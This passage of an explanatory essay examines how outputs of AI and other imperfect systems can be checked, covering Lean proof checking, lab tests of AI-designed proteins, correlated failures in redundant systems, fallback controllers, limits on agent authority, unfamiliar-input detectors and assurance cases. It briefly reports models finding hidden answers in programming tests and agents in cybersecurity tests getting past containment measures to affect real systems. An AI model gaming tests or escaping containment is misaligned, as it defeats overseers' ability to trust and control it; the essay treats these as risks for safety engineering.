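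Fermat's statement takes one line, but the classification needs a long list of groups, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification formally without proving it, and defines most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which are lists of symbols and the equations they satisfy. If a mistake in a definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a mistake added something to the list, every finite simple group would still be on it, and Lean would accept the proof.

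One way to catch such a mistake is to prove known facts about each definition, such as the size of the group. The Lean user in the Zulip Chat Archive expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define but thought proving anything about the definitions would be much harder.

The checking software can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a false proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. The company had found a bug in how Lean extracts part of a text string. For a one-character piece at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole original string. A proof could use both results to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

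The bug was outside Lean's kernel. The false proof used a command that lets Lean rely on compiled code, which meant trusting the compiler too. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and the list for this one included an extra axiom for the compiled code. Anthropic's proof of the theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it cannot have used this command.

To rely on a checked proof, a person therefore has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms, which is far less than 13 million lines. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that people no longer need to write Lean themselves because AI can generate it. This makes it more important that someone reads those parts, since an AI may have written them too.

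Flaws in a proof checker also matter more when a model searches for anything the checker will accept. Trail of Bits found the string bug with the help of GPT-5.6, and models have already found hidden answers in programming tests. A second kernel, written separately, would catch some flaws in the first. Even so, proof checking is about as good as outside checks get. For most mathematical purposes, a correct proof from an unreliable model is as useful as one from a reliable model.

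### Laboratory tests of protein designs

In biology, the check is usually an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that laboratory tests found evidence that proteins designed with its models bind to five target molecules. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the figures for small binding proteins: 35 of 322 designs bound their targets, or 10.9%. Anyone who took each design as a prediction that it would bind would be wrong about nine times in ten. But a laboratory can test many designs. If each succeeds independently with a probability of 10.9%, the chance that at least one of 20 binds is

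$$1 - (1 - 0.109)^{20} \approx 90\%.$$

The successes were very uneven, however. If the 322 designs were divided equally among the five targets, the chances were as follows:

| Target | Designs that bound | Success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% | 99.9% |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% | 93% |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | 80% |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | 62% |
| TrkA | 1 | 1.6% | 27% |

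The last column averages 72%, well below the 90% from the pooled figure. For TrkA, a laboratory would need about 150 designs for a 90% chance of one success, and even that estimate is based on a single protein. A researcher with a new target does not know which row it will resemble.

The 11% is also the result of a whole process that included specialized biology models. One chose the sequences of amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and two others filtered the candidates before anyone made them. Binding is only the first property a drug needs. Faisal points out that OpenAI published no data on binding strength, potency or toxicity. Checking those takes further experiments, which tend to become slower and more expensive as a candidate gets closer to patients.

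If a check makes mistakes, the model's success rate still matters, and a worse model needs a stricter check. Suppose a test passes every good design and 1% of bad ones. If 109 of 1,000 designs are good, about 118 pass, and 92% of those are good. If only one of the 1,000 is good, about 11 pass, and only 9% of those are good. Most of the face classifier's positive results were false for the same reason.

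### When checks are too late or miss too much

A check protects people only if it finishes before anyone acts on the output. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second leaves no time for anyone to review its commands. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid a loan. The result helps it evaluate the model that approved the loan, but if the borrower defaulted, the bank has lost the money by then. If the bank refused the loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

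Checking the model's suggestions also doesn't show what the model missed. Scorzato gives the example of compliance work, where an organization must find violations of rules and the number it misses is crucial. Suppose a bank's model flags 500 of a million payments as possible fraud, and investigators confirm 300. The bank can act on those 300 with confidence, but to learn about the other 999,500 payments, it has to check some of them too. If investigators examine 3,000 at random and find no fraud, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged payments are fraudulent. That still allows for almost 1,000 missed frauds, more than three times as many as they caught.

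Mathematics has this limit too. A model's failure to find a proof does not show that a statement is false. But mathematicians can usually tolerate a missed proof, whereas a doctor who relies on a model to find tumors needs to know how many it misses.

### Redundancy and shared errors

Engineers often combine several imperfect systems in the hope that one will work when another fails. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it, and each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in a million. But some causes may disable both channels at once. If $p$ is the failure rate of each channel and $s$ is the share of its failures that come from such causes, the chance that both fail is approximately

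$$sp + \left((1-s)p\right)^2.$$

| Share of failures in common | Chance that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If the two channels share a tenth of their failures, adding the second still makes the reactor ten times safer, but an engineer who assumed that the channels fail independently would overstate its safety a hundredfold.

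Systems can fail together without sharing any component, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose two spam filters are both like the one in our example, which is wrong on about 3% of all mail but on half of the 5% that is in Portuguese. Even if their errors are independent within each language, both are wrong on a quarter of the Portuguese mail, which is about 1.25% of all mail. That is 14 times the 0.09% we would estimate by multiplying their overall error rates.

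Butler and Finelli made the classic objection to assuming independence. They considered three programs, written by separate teams from the same specification, that vote on each output. The system fails when at least two of them do. If each fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3p^2.$$

With one output per second and a failure probability of one in a million, this gives about one system failure per 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

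They accept the assumption that failures are independent for hardware faults when the components have separate housings and power supplies. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and nothing ensures that separate teams will make mistakes in different places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

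Testing whether programs fail independently is hardest when the programs are very reliable, which is also when the test would be most useful. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, a given pair should fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test still has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute independence for fairly unreliable systems but can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

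This is a strong objection to multiplying small failure probabilities, but a weaker one to redundancy itself. If the reliability target is modest, engineers can test the combined system without assuming anything about how its parts fail. About 30,000 realistic demands without a joint failure support a claim that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands.

The same problem arises when one language model reviews another's work. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, as in the experiments that Pan and colleagues cite. Models from different companies may share fewer errors, but they learn from much of the same web text, so it is unsafe to assume that their errors are independent.

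Pan and colleagues also cite a result about agents that pass work along a chain. Without new information from outside, the chain cannot do better than one ideal decision maker with all the information the agents started with. A reviewer that runs a program or looks up the original document brings in new evidence, so it is likely to be a better check than one that only rereads the first model's answer. Lean is an extreme example, because its kernel does not fail in the ways a language model does.

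### Fallback controllers and limits on authority

Another approach is to let a network run a system in normal conditions and have a simple controller take over when danger is near. Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. It needs

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ meters}$$

to stop, plus 10 meters if the brakes take half a second to respond. A fallback controller could brake whenever the measured distance to a stationary obstacle falls to 50 meters. Engineers can review that rule without knowing anything about the network that steers the car. However bad the network's decisions are, the car will stop in time, provided that the distance reading is right and the brakes work.

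A rule that stops a car when an obstacle is too close is simple because distance is easy to measure. If the car needs a camera and a second network to recognize the obstacle, the fallback is only as reliable as that network. The fallback action must also be safe and available. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a hospital that refers every doubtful scan to a radiologist needs enough radiologists to read them.

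For AI agents, the closest equivalent is to restrict what they can do. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as one would for a junior operator, but limiting its authority as if it were an untrusted account on a computer system. Separate software should enforce the limits so that the agent cannot waive them. For example, if a payment system refuses any refund above $100 without human approval, the agent cannot lose more than $100 on any refund it issues alone. This limits how much each failure can cost without requiring an estimate of how often failures occur, although the agent could still issue many wrong refunds.

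These barriers can also fail. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity tests in which agents affected real systems after getting past the measures meant to contain them or using network access that testers had left open. A barrier is good evidence of safety only if the agent cannot get around it, and that also has to be tested.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

When developers have no simple rule for identifying danger, they can try to detect inputs unlike the training data and refer those inputs to a person. Some detectors use a network's internal activity, and others are networks trained to recognize outliers or uncertain predictions.

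A detector can be helpful without being very reliable. Suppose a model is wrong in 300 of 10,000 cases, and a detector flags 61% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. One of the tools that Pinconschi and colleagues compared had performed about this well in earlier tests. The detector would flag 183 wrong answers and 194 right ones. Among the 9,623 cases left, 117 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 3% to 1.2%. That may be well worth the work of reviewing 377 cases, but it does not bring an ordinary classifier's error rate down to one in a million.

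Developers also cannot easily know how well a detector will work on inputs nobody has anticipated. They can test it on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, but these are not a random sample of the ones it will receive. Some dangerous inputs also look familiar. If a network learned to recognize wolves by the snow around them, it could mistake a husky in snow for a wolf, and a detector might easily let the photograph through because only the combination of husky and snow is unusual.

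If the detector is a neural network, someone has to establish its reliability too, and adding a third network to monitor it would repeat the problem. This regress can stop at a check simple enough for people to review, such as the braking rule or Lean's kernel. It can also stop at a detector whose error rate someone has measured, but that rate holds only for conditions like those of the measurement.

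### Assurance cases

Most real systems use several of these checks together. An assurance case is a structured argument that such a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Dong and colleagues describe how to build one for a machine that contains a neural network:

1. Set a target for the whole system, for example that it should be at least as safe as a human operator or an existing system without AI.
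2. List the hazards, and work backward from each accident to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.
3. Divide the target among the components, so that each has a maximum failure rate.
4. Collect evidence that each component meets its limit. For a classifier, they state the limit as a probability of error on an input drawn at random from actual use.

They tested their framework partly on simulated underwater vehicles, which make a convenient example. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a vehicle passes 10 obstacles per mission and may collide on at most 1 mission in 100,000. It collides if its camera network misses an obstacle and its sonar backup then fails to stop it. If the sonar stops the vehicle in 99% of the cases the network misses, the network's miss rate $p$ must satisfy

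$$10 \times p \times 0.01 \leq \frac{1}{100{,}000},$$

so the network may miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. Engineers can support that claim with about 30,000 obstacles and no misses. Without the backup, the limit would be 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million obstacles.

The backup saves 99% of the testing only if the sonar catches 99% of the obstacles that the network misses, and that catch rate needs evidence too. If murky water or odd shapes make both systems miss obstacles, the sonar might catch only 80% of those the network misses. The network could then miss no more than 1 obstacle in 200,000, and supporting that claim would take tests on about 600,000 obstacles.

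To show that the sonar catches 99% of the obstacles the network misses, engineers would need to see it catch about 300 of them without a failure. If the network misses 1 in 10,000, finding that many takes about 3 million obstacles, so adding the sonar no longer reduces the testing needed. Engineers can instead test the sonar alone on 300 obstacles, but they then have to assume that it does equally well on the obstacles the network would have missed. This is Butler and Finelli's objection again. The reduction in testing depends on an assumption about shared errors, which a reviewer can see and challenge if the assurance case is written out.

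The argument can also become outdated, because changes to a system can invalidate earlier evidence. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend that each case state which changes should trigger a new assessment. Dong and colleagues suggest that engineers keep estimating the key quantities while the system is in use. They acknowledge that nobody has a definitive method for setting safety targets for systems that learn, or for dividing those targets among components.

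Aviation regulators rely on arguments of this kind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a person and systems that work with a person as a team, but not more advanced automation. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, document how they chose the data and trained the model, and monitor whether the system stays within those conditions in use.

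A person can also check the model's answers, but people miss errors too. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. A technician who has seen hundreds of correct answers has little reason to look up the next one. Before relying on technicians to catch the model's errors, an airline would have to measure how many they catch, which becomes harder as the errors become rarer.
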